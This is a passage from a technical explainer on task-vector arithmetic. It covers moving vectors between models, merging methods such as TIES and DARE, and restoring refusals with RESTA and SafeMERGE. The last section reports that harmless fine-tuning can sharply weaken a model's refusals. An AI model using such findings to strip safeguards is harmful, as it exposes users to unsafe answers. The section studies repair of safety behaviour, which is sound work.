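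An experiment with the instruction vector of the finished OLMo 2 is also evidence for unlocking. Adding the vector to checkpoint 3 raised its IFEval score from 15.7 to 68.3, not far below the finished assistant's 75.6. Its GSM8K score rose only from 24.4 to 40.2, compared with the assistant's 85.3. Checkpoint 3 was evidently close enough to the finished model for instruction following to transfer, so missing maths skill explains its weaker maths result better than distance does. An earlier checkpoint that scored at chance on MMLU gained only about a point on IFEval. Its MMLU score fell from 25.0 to 1.4, far below chance, so it had probably stopped giving answers in a form that could be scored.

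A better experiment would continue training checkpoint 3 in two runs, one with maths and one without, and pick a version from each that had moved equally far from checkpoint 3. Adding the same maths vector to both would show how much the target's maths ability matters at a fixed distance.

Even a failed transfer can be a useful starting point for fine-tuning. Adding checkpoint 1's vector to checkpoint 5 lowered its score to 19.6, but fine-tuning the resulting model raised it to 78.6, compared with 75.5 for fine-tuning checkpoint 5 directly. The comparison is slightly unfair because creating the vector had already required one round of maths training.

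### Matching neurons before adding

Moving a task vector between two models with no common ancestor requires working out which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. Ainsworth and colleagues look for an ordering of one network's neurons that brings it as close as possible to the other. Their fastest method compares only the weights, so it needs no data. It finds the best ordering for one layer while holding the others fixed, and goes through the layers repeatedly until nothing improves. Another method runs the same inputs through both networks and pairs neurons that respond similarly. A third learns the ordering by training, which gives the best matches but takes much more computation.

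Matching removed the barrier between separately trained classifiers of handwritten digits, and between classifiers of small photos if the networks were wide enough. On ImageNet, it lowered the barrier by 67%. A barrier remained between narrow networks, either because the search missed a good ordering or because reordering can't account for all the differences between them. Crisostomi extends matching from pairs to collections of networks.

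Reordering neurons takes extra care in language models because they are transformers, and moving single neurons between a transformer's attention heads would change what it computes. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) proposes TransFusion, a method that first pairs whole heads across the two models and then reorders the neurons within each pair. It pairs heads by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which don't depend on the order of the neurons. It then reorders the task vector to match and adds it to the target model.

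TransFusion needs no data, but both models must have the same architecture. The main tests used two versions of CLIP pretrained on different image collections. Accuracy on satellite photos rose from 49.0% to 54.0%, and gains on three other tasks ranged from 0.2 to 3.6 points. Simply adding the task vector lowered accuracy on all four tasks, by up to 22 points. But the donor model had reached over 95% on three of the tasks after fine-tuning, including satellite photos, so most of what it had learned did not transfer.

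### Filtering the vector with the target's gradients

A different approach leaves the order of the weights alone and discards the parts of the vector that would harm the target. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, call their version GradFix. They run a few labelled examples through the target and compute the gradient $g$, which shows how a small increase in each weight would change the loss. An entry of the vector survives only if it has the opposite sign to the gradient:

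$$\delta_i = \begin{cases}\lambda\tau_i & \text{if } \tau_i \text{ and } g_i \text{ have opposite signs}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the task vector is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) and the gradient is (−1, −2, 0.5). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives −0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.15, so adding a small amount of the full vector would raise the loss. Only the first entry of the vector has the opposite sign to the gradient, so GradFix keeps (0.2, 0, 0), for which the sum is −0.2. To a first approximation, the filtered vector can never raise the loss, but the approximation only holds for small changes. With several examples, GradFix decides the sign of each gradient entry by a vote across the examples.

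With one labelled example per class, GradFix raised a CLIP model's accuracy on the satellite photos from 49.4% to 61.9%. Fine-tuning on the same examples reached 56.6%, and fine-tuning on the full dataset reached 98.7%. GradFix's advantage can disappear with more examples. On another set of aerial photos, with five examples per class, fine-tuning reached 73.0% and GradFix 71.6%.

GradFix also moved vectors from T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned relative. The average score over five text classification tasks rose from 43.5% to 58.5%, compared with 89.4% for full fine-tuning. The starting score is surprisingly low for an instruction-tuned model, since guessing would give about 43%. Part of the gain may therefore come from answering in the format the test requires.

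Another experiment filtered the vector using the signs of the weight changes from fully fine-tuning the target, instead of the estimated gradient. Average accuracy on five image tasks rose to 85.7%, compared with 64.5% for GradFix and 94.7% for direct fine-tuning. The filter came from a model that had already learned the task, so this result doesn't show that the donor's vector contained most of the skill. Applying the same filter to a random vector would be a useful control.

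### Models of different widths

If the target has wider layers than the donor, no reordering can make the vector fit. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, solve this with a method called Theseus, which compares the activations (the numbers passing between layers) instead of the weights:

1. Run the same inputs through both base models and record what goes into and comes out of each layer.
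2. For each layer, find the matrix $T_{\text{in}}$ that best turns the donor's inputs into the target's, and the matrix $T_{\text{out}}$ that does the same for the outputs. Both must preserve lengths and angles.
3. Convert that layer's part of the vector with $\tau_{\text{target}} = T_{\text{out}}^\top\,\tau_{\text{donor}}\,T_{\text{in}}$ and add it to the target.

In the two-neuron example, the inputs 1 and −1 give activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in network A, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in network B. The matrix that maps A's activations to B's swaps the two entries, and applying it to A's task vector gives the reordered vector in the table. Theseus can also rotate directions that are spread over many neurons, which reordering cannot do.

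The rule about lengths and angles keeps the method stable when there is little data. With 32 images, an unrestricted fit cut the average score on eight image tasks from 58.8% to 42.4%, while Theseus raised it to 64.6%. With 1,600 images, Theseus reached 69.5%, which is about a third of the gain from direct fine-tuning, which reached 90.4%. Passing a random vector through the same matrices raised accuracy by less than half a point, so the gain comes from the donor's vector.

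Theseus also moved vectors from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, training a new classifier on top of the frozen target model. With 640 examples, the classifier scored 57.9% without the vector and 79.9% with it, compared with 87.9% for full fine-tuning. With 3,200 examples, the vector's advantage shrank from 22 points to 4.

*Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiCo, a newer method that does better on images. One training step on one token changes a layer's weights by $-\eta\,g^\top x$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, both written as rows. A task vector is a sum of such products, so BiCo matches the two models' layer inputs, as Theseus does, but matches gradients on the output side. This requires a task loss as well as example inputs. With 100 examples,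 BiCo raised a wider target model from 57.7% to 76.5%, a little over half of the way to the 92.9% reached by direct fine-tuning.

The Theseus and BiCo papers compared methods on the same pair of CLIP models, which have identical architectures but different pretraining data. The table shows the share of the gap between the untouched target model and direct fine-tuning that each method closed on eight image tasks. Methods that need examples received five per class.

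| Method | What it needs | Theseus paper | BiCo paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Nothing | 1% | −26% |
| TransFusion | Nothing | 4% | 5% |
| GradFix | Labelled examples | 41% | 28% |
| Theseus | Example inputs | 42% | 22% |
| BiCo | Examples and a task loss | – | 58% |

Each method ranks first in its own paper. The Theseus paper's reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because its starting scores on three of the eight tasks are almost identical to those of a different, wider model. Correcting those scores would lower every average gain by nearly two points. Theseus and GradFix normally use labelled validation data to set the coefficient, while Son and colleagues emphasize that BiCo needs no such tuning.

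The evidence for language models is thin, consisting of the text classification tasks and a summarization test in which Theseus improved the target's score by 36.5% relative to its starting score. None of these experiments moved a chat vector between two unrelated modern assistants, so a developer who wants to do that would be relying on results from image classifiers.

### A compatibility check

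A developer can rule out most bad pairs before running a full set of benchmarks:

1. Compare the configuration files and tokenizers. If the vocabularies differ only by added tokens, leave out the input and output matrices. If the same token numbers mean different things throughout, don't use plain addition.
2. Trace both models to their immediate parents, and subtract the parent that the donor's developers actually started from.
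3. If the ancestry is unclear, measure the distance between the large weight matrices of the target and the donor's base. Unrelated matrices of equal size are nearly orthogonal, which puts them about 1.4 times their own size apart. The post-training changes that Altaf measured were far smaller, but values near 100% are ambiguous, because heavily trained specialists can move that far from their base.
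4. Mix the target with the donor's base at several ratios, including half and half, and measure the loss on ordinary text. A clear rise above both endpoints means the two are not linearly connected.
5. Add the vector at full strength and at half strength, then read some answers before scoring them. Run the scores on several benchmarks.

The clearest signs of a mismatch are garbled text, endless repetition and a sharp rise in loss on ordinary text. Lower scores than the target had before the vector was added are another sign, though a small drop may come from the donor's own training, as it did for Llama 3.1 on MMLU. Results on a single benchmark can be misleading. Adding checkpoint 1's vector to checkpoint 4 more than halved checkpoint 4's GSM8K score but raised its MATH-500 score from 11.6 to 19.2.

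Tuning the coefficient can hide a mismatch between a task vector and its target model. In the Theseus paper, plain addition between the two CLIP models left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 60.6% compared with 60.3% without it. Son and colleagues saw it fall from 62.2% to 54.2%. The results probably differ because the Theseus paper tuned the coefficient, and a small enough coefficient makes any vector harmless. If the best coefficient is close to zero, the vector is probably incompatible with the target, even if accuracy hasn't dropped.

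## Combining several additions and setting their strength

Suppose a developer wants one model that knows law, follows instructions and solves maths problems, and has a task vector for each ability, all taken from the same raw model. The simplest way to combine them is to add all three:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{raw}} + \lambda_1\tau_{\text{law}} + \lambda_2\tau_{\text{instruct}} + \lambda_3\tau_{\text{maths}}$$

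Cao and colleagues combined vectors this way when they added half a medical vector to half an instruction vector. Each additional vector makes the coefficients harder to set, because a vector's coefficient controls both how much of that vector's ability the model gains and how much the vector interferes with the others.

### Why summed vectors interfere

When two specialized models have different values for the same weight, no coefficients can make the merged model match both. Suppose the weight is 1.0 in the raw model, legal training raises it to 1.4 and maths training lowers it to 0.7. The two vectors then contain +0.4 and −0.3 at that position. Adding both gives 1.1, which is 0.3 below the legal model's value and 0.4 above the maths model's. Doubling both coefficients gives 1.2, which is closer to the legal model's value but further from the maths model's.

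In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) looked for such conflicts among models fine-tuned on eleven language tasks. They kept only the largest 20% of each model's changes, which were enough to preserve its performance. Even then, some weights had moved in opposite directions in different models, and the share of such weights grew as more models were combined. Task vectors can conflict in this way even if they are nearly orthogonal, as Ilharco and colleagues found them to be. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal but change the second weight in opposite directions.

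Differences in the size of the weight changes also cause problems. Song and Zheng point out that models trained for longer or at a higher learning rate have larger changes, which can dominate the sum. Qin and colleagues measured an enormous gap in size between further-pretraining and post-training vectors.

Subtracting the wrong parent causes another kind of overlap. If the legal and maths specialists both come from an instruction-tuned model but the developer subtracts the raw model from each, the sum contains the chat vector twice. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, argue that some overlap remains even with the right parent, because training on maths or code also reinforces instruction following. They therefore shrink each task vector most in the layers where the specialist's total change from the raw model points in nearly the same direction as the chat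 vector. When they added maths and code vectors to Gemma 2 9B, shrinking them this way raised the GSM8K score from 83.5% to 84.6% and the HumanEval score from 64.6% to 65.9%, which is two more problems out of 164. Because these gains are small, the remaining overlap seems to have done little harm there.

### Weight disentanglement

Comparing weights can't settle whether two vectors interfere, because a conflict matters only if it changes the model's answers. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, therefore define the condition in terms of outputs. A model $f$ is weight-disentangled for a set of tasks if each task vector changes its output only on that task's own inputs. With $D_t$ as the inputs of task $t$, and no input belonging to two tasks,

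$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_s \lambda_s\tau_s\Big)=\begin{cases} f(x;\,\theta_0+\lambda_t\tau_t) & \text{if } x \text{ is in } D_t\\ f(x;\,\theta_0) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks}\end{cases}$$

A disentangled model with every vector added answers a maths problem exactly as it would with the maths vector alone. That answer may still be wrong, because a disentangled model can be bad at all its tasks.

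Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure disentanglement error by counting the predictions that change when they add a second vector to the first. If the maths vector changes 3% of the legal answers and the legal vector changes 5% of the maths answers, the error is 0.08. For a small CLIP model, the error was low near the original weights and rose when both coefficients exceeded 1. That would explain why the best coefficient for a sum is usually below 1.

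The definition suits law and maths better than instruction following. Almost any request to an assistant is an instruction, so a legal question belongs to both the legal task and the instruction-following task, and the chat vector is supposed to change the answer. The developer therefore needs to know whether the legal content stays correct while the form of the answer changes.

Vectors can interact even when each is harmless alone. Up to second order, the change in one output when two vectors are added is

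$$\tau_1^\top\nabla f+\tau_2^\top\nabla f+\tfrac12\tau_1^\top H\tau_1+\tfrac12\tau_2^\top H\tau_2+\tau_1^\top H\tau_2$$

where $H$ describes how the output curves as the weights change. The last term is the interaction, which makes the effect of one vector depend on the other. Tangent-space training removes it by fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model, in which only the first two terms exist. The model is then disentangled if $\tau_2^\top\nabla f$ is zero on the first task's inputs and $\tau_1^\top\nabla f$ is zero on the second's. Linearity doesn't guarantee that, but it leaves fewer ways for the vectors to interfere.

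Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this by adding vectors for eight image tasks to CLIP. With ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest model averaged 71.4% accuracy, or 76.5% of the separate specialists' scores. With tangent-space training, it averaged 76.5% accuracy, or 85.4% of the specialists' scores. The gain was smaller on the largest model, which averaged 88.5% with tangent-space training and 85.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who downloads finished specialists can't use the method, because it changes how the specialists are trained.

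In another experiment, they fine-tuned networks that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. One type of network averaged 48.5% on the separate tasks, but adding its task vectors together gave 5.5%, barely above the 5.3% it scored before any training. The separability that allows skills to be combined by addition therefore seems to arise during pretraining.

### What a proof can say about related tasks

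Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove conditions under which adding task vectors works, and they do not assume that the model is linear. They study a one-layer transformer with one attention head on binary classification tasks. Each task has a pattern, a unit vector $\mu$. In each input, some tokens equal $\mu$, some equal $-\mu$ and the rest are irrelevant. The correct label depends on whether $\mu$ or $-\mu$ is more common.

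The relation between two tasks is then a single number, $\alpha=\mu_1^\top\mu_2$. It is 0 for unrelated tasks, positive for tasks that help each other and negative for tasks that contradict each other. If the first vector has a coefficient of 1 and the second a coefficient of $\lambda$, the combined model does well on both tasks when

$$\alpha\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad \lambda\ge 1-\alpha+\beta$$

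where $\beta$ is small. The error on the first task can grow with $\lambda\beta$, so the coefficient shouldn't be much larger than necessary. Unrelated tasks need the second vector at about full strength. With $\alpha=0.8$, a coefficient slightly above 0.2 is enough, because the first vector already teaches most of the second task. For contradictory tasks, no coefficient gives a small error on both.

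The same pattern appeared in an experiment where the model had to tell odd digits from even ones and the digits' color was a clue to the answer. When color indicated opposite answers in the two tasks, the combined model scored 17 and 34 points below the separate specialists, even with the best coefficient. For unrelated tasks, the losses were 3 and 6 points. A developer might meet the same problem when combining a specialist trained to reply in one word with one trained to explain its reasoning.

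The "pretrained" model in the proof has random weights, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that addition fails in real networks that start from random weights. Addition probably works in the proof because the tasks' patterns are already separate directions in the input, whereas a real network has to learn to separate them. The theorem helps explain how related tasks affect each other's coefficients, but not why addition works in large language models.

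### TIES: trim, choose a sign, average

TIES, the method that Yadav and colleagues propose, combines task vectors in three steps:

1. Keep the largest changes in each vector, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have that sign, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by a coefficient and add it to the base model.

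The table applies this to three toy vectors, keeping the largest two changes in each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal vector | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Instruction vector | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Maths vector | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Plain sum | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Plain average | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

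The plain sum gives weight 2 the right value for instruction following, but moves weight 3 about twice as far as either the legal or the maths specialist did. Halving the sum would correct weight 3 but leave weight 2 with only half the change it needs. TIES gives both a reasonable value. At weight 1, where the vectors conflict, TIES keeps only the legal change, which determines the sign because it is larger than the other two combined. Some descriptions therefore mislead by calling this a majority vote.

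TIES would therefore resolve almost every conflict in favor of a vector much larger than the others. That makes it a doubtful choice for combining a chat vector with a specialist model further pretrained on billions of tokens.

Yadav and colleagues combined seven specialists made from T5-Large, an older language model. The separate specialists averaged 88.8%, while the merged model averaged 73.3% with plain addition and 76.9% with TIES. With only two tasks, both methods almost matched the separate specialists, so a developer combining two or three vectors may gain little from TIES. On the smaller T5-Base, TIES with its fixed settings, which are meant for developers with no data for tuning, did worse than plain addition, at 69.7% against 73.2%.

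The coefficient mattered at least as much as the more elaborate steps of trimming and choosing signs. On T5-Base, TIES scored 74.5% on the tuning data. The score fell to 73.0% without trimming, 73.1% without choosing signs, and 72.0% with the coefficient fixed at 1.

Better signs could still improve TIES a great deal. When Yadav and colleagues merged adapters for eleven tasks, TIES scored 66.4%. With signs taken from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, it scored 72.0%, close to that model's own 73.1%. But finding those signs required the joint training that merging is meant to avoid.

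### DARE: drop at random and rescale

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, a method that thins out the vectors regardless of the size of the changes. It sets each change to zero with probability $p$ and divides the remaining changes by $1-p$. With $p=0.5$, the toy legal vector (0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1) might become (1.2, 0, 0, 0.2). The thinned vectors overlap in fewer places, and the developer adds them as usual.

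A layer mostly computes weighted sums, which is why this can work. If all four inputs are 1, the original legal vector adds 1.3 to the output and the thinned one adds 1.4. On average over many random draws, the two are equal. The random error has variance

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j(\Delta w_j x_j)^2$$

where $\Delta w_j$ is the change to a weight and $x_j$ is its input. The factor in front is 1 at $p=0.5$, 9 at $p=0.9$ and 99 at $p=0.99$. The error also grows with the size of the changes. Yu and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes weights by less than 0.002, but further pretraining can change them by about 0.03, and DARE then fails.

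Within that limit, Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes in many fine-tuned models without much loss in performance, and 99% in a maths model with 70 billion weights. They had to rescale the remaining changes, because dropping even 30% or 40% without rescaling noticeably hurt performance. They take these results to confirm that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the base model already has.

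The redundancy is real, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning only unlocks abilities the model already had. The surviving changes are scaled up to ten or a hundred times their original size, so together they make up for the ones dropped. This shows that the effect is spread over many weights and that few of them are essential. The surviving changes could still contain a new ability, because 1% of 70 billion weights is 700 million, which could store a lot of new information.

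Researchers also disagree about why DARE works. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary. On its account, the product of each parameter change and the gradient of the loss has to be random. The sum of those products is, to a first approximation, the effect on the loss, so an edit that roughly preserves the sum should roughly preserve performance.

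### MergeBench: new abilities against old knowledge

Most early tests used small models and narrow tasks. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights, half of them only pretrained and half also instruction-tuned. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model for instruction following, maths, coding, multilingual tasks and safety, then merged each model's five copies. To measure forgetting, they tested the merged models on general knowledge, reading comprehension, medical questions and translation.

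The table shows new abilities as a percentage of the specialists' scores and old knowledge as a percentage of the base model's, both averaged over the eight bases. Localize-and-Stitch trains a mask to find the changes that matter for each task and discards the others. Its data-free version keeps the largest changes.

| Method | New abilities | Old knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the specialists | 83.1 | 91.0 |
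| Plain addition, tuned coefficient | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| TIES | 84.8 | 91.7 |
| DARE | 83.1 | 87.1 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 89.7 | 87.8 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, data-free | 89.1 | 89.8 |

He and colleagues conclude that small coefficients and sparse changes protect old knowledge. The first two rows differ only in the coefficient, because averaging five specialists is the same as adding their vectors with a coefficient of 0.2. Plain addition usually needed a larger coefficient to do well on the new tasks, and on average it lost more old knowledge. But on the two larger instruction-tuned models, tuned addition kept about 6 or 7 points more old knowledge than averaging. Developers would be most likely to start from these models, so the rule needs checking in each case.

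The evidence on sparsity is also mixed. Localize-and-Stitch with a trained mask kept slightly less old knowledge than plain addition, although He and colleagues list it among the effective methods. It does matter which changes a method keeps. TIES kept more old knowledge than DARE on seven of the eight base models and matched it on the other. DARE kept less than plain addition on average, mainly because of large losses on the two larger instruction-tuned models, but it kept more on four base models.

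Merging kept over 90% of the specialists' scores on the larger base models, but at best about 80% on the small ones without instruction tuning. Scores were also higher with instruction-tuned bases, which He and colleagues attribute to the longer training the specialists share. Another likely reason is that an instruction-tuned base can already do much of each task, so less of the specialists' performance can be lost in merging.

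Simple addition also did well in Chen and colleagues' test on Gemma. TIES and DARE both scored within about a point of it on maths and code, though with mild settings that kept 70% of the weight changes.

Song and Zheng's survey describes two newer methods that try to combine the strengths of both. DELLA still drops changes at random but takes their size into account. CABS checks for conflicts before trimming and balances the vectors so that none dominates. The survey compares methods mainly by what each requires and whether it handles conflicts, not by scores on a common test, so it gives a developer little reason to start with anything more complicated than addition.

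### Finding the coefficients

A sweep over one coefficient, as for mixing a specialist with its base, is easy to extend to a shared coefficient for several vectors. Separate coefficients are harder. Ten values for each of three vectors make 1,000 combinations, so a developer needs a shorter route:

1. Set aside tuning and test questions as for mixing with the base, now covering every ability being added. If an ability has too few questions, tune on a similar task. He and colleagues tuned maths on science and maths questions from MMLU, for instance, but they also used MMLU to measure old knowledge, an overlap that is better avoided.
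2. Build the models with one vector, with each pair and with all three, which makes seven. Count how many legal answers change when the maths vector is added, and so on. This shows which vectors interfere before any search begins.
3. Try a shared coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. If one vector is far larger than the rest, keep that specialist at full strength and vary only what is added to it.
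4. Starting from the best result, change one coefficient at a time. Four new values for each of three vectors take 12 more models. Repeat only if the gains exceed the noise.
5. If two abilities still damage each other, try TIES. Testing three levels of trimming with ten coefficients takes 30 models. DARE takes as many, and needs repeating with different random draws.
6. Run the final test once, on the chosen model and on each specialist.

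He et al. found that this kind of tuning can take longer than the merging itself, and that TIES and DARE took the most time in total. They recommend starting with a plain average, then trying plain addition or the data-free version of Localize-and-Stitch if tuning data are available.

A rough calculation suggests that the search takes far less computation than training on a large dataset, but can take more than training on a small one. If testing one model takes 2,000 answers of 500 tokens each, testing 30 models means generating 30 million tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model. The MergeBench maths specialists made two passes over 591,000 examples before any reinforcement learning. If those examples also averaged 500 tokens, the search would take less than 2% of the computation used for that training. The language specialists trained on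 only 5,940 examples, so under the same assumptions the search would take 1.7 times as much computation as training one of them.

Merging saves the most computation when the specialists already exist. He and colleagues estimate that training several specialists takes about as much computation as training one model on all the tasks. The jointly trained models usually did better on those tasks than the merged models, but lost more of the base model's knowledge.

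## Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

A model can lose its refusals even when it is fine-tuned only on harmless data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 harmless instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests that it answered unsafely rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they trained a LoRA adapter instead, the share was 2.4% with 100 examples and 44.8% with 5,000. Reasoning training can weaken refusals too, as *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* reports for the DeepSeek-R1 models.

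General damage to the model can't be the whole explanation for the loss, even though the same 100 examples also cut its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tests that explanation by comparing harmless multilingual fine-tuning with random weight changes of the same size. Fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe Korean answers, as judged by a safety classifier, by 14.1 points, while neither of two random changes had a detectable effect. The rate also rose by 4.5 points when fine-tuning a model to summarize news made it better at that task.

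It is hard to predict how much fine-tuning will lower a model's refusal rate. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights, in 16 combinations of model and subject. The average refusal rate fell in 15 of them. Maths training lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, but code training lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 64.5 points in Llama 3.2 3B.

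### Suppressed or erased?

Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models still represent harmful requests as harmful, and that training has only disrupted the step from that representation to a refusal. Their best evidence is that a little retraining restored the refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, retraining on ten examples of refusals brought unsafe answers down to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000, it took 50. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to recognize every kind of harm in the test, so the model probably still had much of that ability.

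But a model that had learned to refuse everything would get the same score. The researchers checked the repaired models on MMLU and two similar tests, but these usually compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model could do well on them while refusing every request in conversation. In another experiment, they started each reply with "I'm sorry", which cut one model's unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. This result also fits the idea that refusals were suppressed, although the prefix supplies the beginning of the refusal.

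A third experiment provides less evidence than it seems to. At the first token of the reply, Guo and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations after the final layer with those from the model before fine-tuning. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. But in any language model, those activations almost completely determine the next token, so replacing them would have had this effect whatever fine-tuning had done to the earlier layers.

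### Adding a safety vector

A chat vector brings some refusals with it, as Huang and colleagues found with their Chinese models, but also everything else in instruction tuning. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced RESTA, a method that aims to add back refusals alone. They subtracted a version of Llama 2 7B Chat without safeguards from the ordinary version and added the difference to fine-tuned models.

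The method assumes that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned base teaches the task and also removes some amount $\mu$ of the safety vector:

$$\theta_{\text{specialized}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{task}} - \mu\,\tau_{\text{safe}}$$

Adding the vector back with coefficient $\lambda$ then gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{task}} - (\mu-\lambda)\,\tau_{\text{safe}}$$

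If the coefficient $\lambda$ equals $\mu$, the refusals return and the specialist keeps its skill. A smaller coefficient repairs only part of the loss, and a larger one makes the model more cautious than it was originally. Nobody can calculate $\mu$ from the weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 throughout.

RESTA was tested on five versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuned on Chinese, Hindi or English instructions, code or maths. On CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories created for the same study, it reduced unsafe answers on average from 33.57% to 12.17% after adapter tuning and from 22.16% to 4.34% after full tuning. These results include a DARE step, which removes some of the weight changes made by fine-tuning. Without DARE the rates were 13.22% and 4.68%, so the safety vector accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The original Llama 2 gave unsafe answers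 to 2.18% of the questions, so even with RESTA the adapter-tuned models were more than five times as likely to answer unsafely.

HarmfulQA is better evidence than CatQA, because it covers different topics and some CatQA questions were used to make the vector. On HarmfulQA, adding the vector reduced unsafe answers from 18.21% to 5.44% after adapter tuning and from 10.6% to 2.16% after full tuning. No score on the five specialist tasks fell by more than two points.

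Later papers differ on how cleanly a vector can isolate safety. *LSSF* (2026) extracts a low-rank part of the safety vector and adds only that. According to Seth and colleagues' summary, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) concludes that the weight changes that affect safety and those that affect capability are not linearly separable. If so, adding a safety vector will usually change some of the specialized model's other behavior.

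### Merging only some of the layers

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) leaves many of the specialist's layers unchanged to protect its skill. It requires the specialist's LoRA adapter and a second adapter, trained on the same instruction-tuned base with examples of safe answers to harmful requests. A developer can train the second adapter once and reuse it for other specialists.

For each adapted matrix, the method works as follows:

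1. Subtract the raw pretrained weights from the instruction-tuned ones. The difference $V$ stands for the safety training, though it contains the rest of instruction tuning too.
2. Compute $C = VV^\top/\lVert V\rVert$. Multiplying the specialist's change $\Delta W$ by $C$ emphasizes the directions in which instruction tuning moved the weights most.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between $\Delta W$ and $C\,\Delta W$. Leave the matrix alone if the similarity is above a threshold, usually about 0.7.
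4. Otherwise, replace the change with a weighted average of the two adapters' changes. The specialist's share was typically 70% or 80%.

Suppose a matrix has two directions and instruction tuning moved it only along the first, so $V = (1, 0)$. If the specialist's change is (0.6, 0.8), multiplying it by $C$ leaves (0.6, 0). The similarity is 0.6, so the method merges this matrix.

Suppose the specialist's change is (−1, 0), the exact reverse of the safety training. Multiplying it by $C$ leaves it unchanged, so the similarity is 1 and the method does not merge the matrix. Reversing the sign of $\Delta W$ never alters the similarity, so the test can't detect changes opposed to the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues say it detects both opposed and orthogonal ones. The score measures how much of a change lies along the directions of instruction tuning, not whether the change strengthens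 or weakens refusals.

The method nevertheless did well in experiments with four models fine-tuned on school maths (GSM8K) and on questions about biomedical research (PubMedQA). Each cell of this table gives accuracy on PubMedQA, then the percentage of unsafe answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Instruction-tuned base | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
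| Llama 2 7B | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 57.1 / 5.8 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 / 11.3 | 78.8 / 23.5 | 75.7 / 10.3 | 79.0 / 9.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 73.6 / 18.2 | 79.6 / 26.0 | 75.8 / 18.5 | 80.3 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.2 / 14.2 | 78.8 / 20.2 | 74.2 / 15.7 | 79.5 / 11.1 |

On Llama 2, RESTA produced fewer unsafe answers than SafeMERGE but lost nearly all the medical skill. On the other three models, SafeMERGE was better on both measures. The maths results are similar. For Qwen2.5, RESTA cut accuracy from 77.0% to 56.3%, while SafeMERGE reached 78.4%.

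The comparison is somewhat unfair to RESTA. Its original data were unavailable, so Djuhera and colleagues rebuilt the safety vector from other data, and their version reduced the models' skill far more than Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported. SafeMERGE also benefited from new safety training, which added refusals as well as restoring them in three of its models and explains how those models could end up safer than they were before fine-tuning.

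Seth and colleagues found the same ranking on a medical version of Llama 3.2 3B. Fine-tuning had lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. SafeMERGE raised the rate to 72.0%, with a medical accuracy of 53.1%, while RESTA raised it to 60.0%, with an accuracy of 46.5%. But adding a safety vector to the whole model at a coefficient of 0.2 also raised the rate to 72.0%, with an accuracy of 50.0%. Choosing layers may therefore help less than the comparison with RESTA suggests. Merging the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a useful control.

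### Refusing without changing the weights

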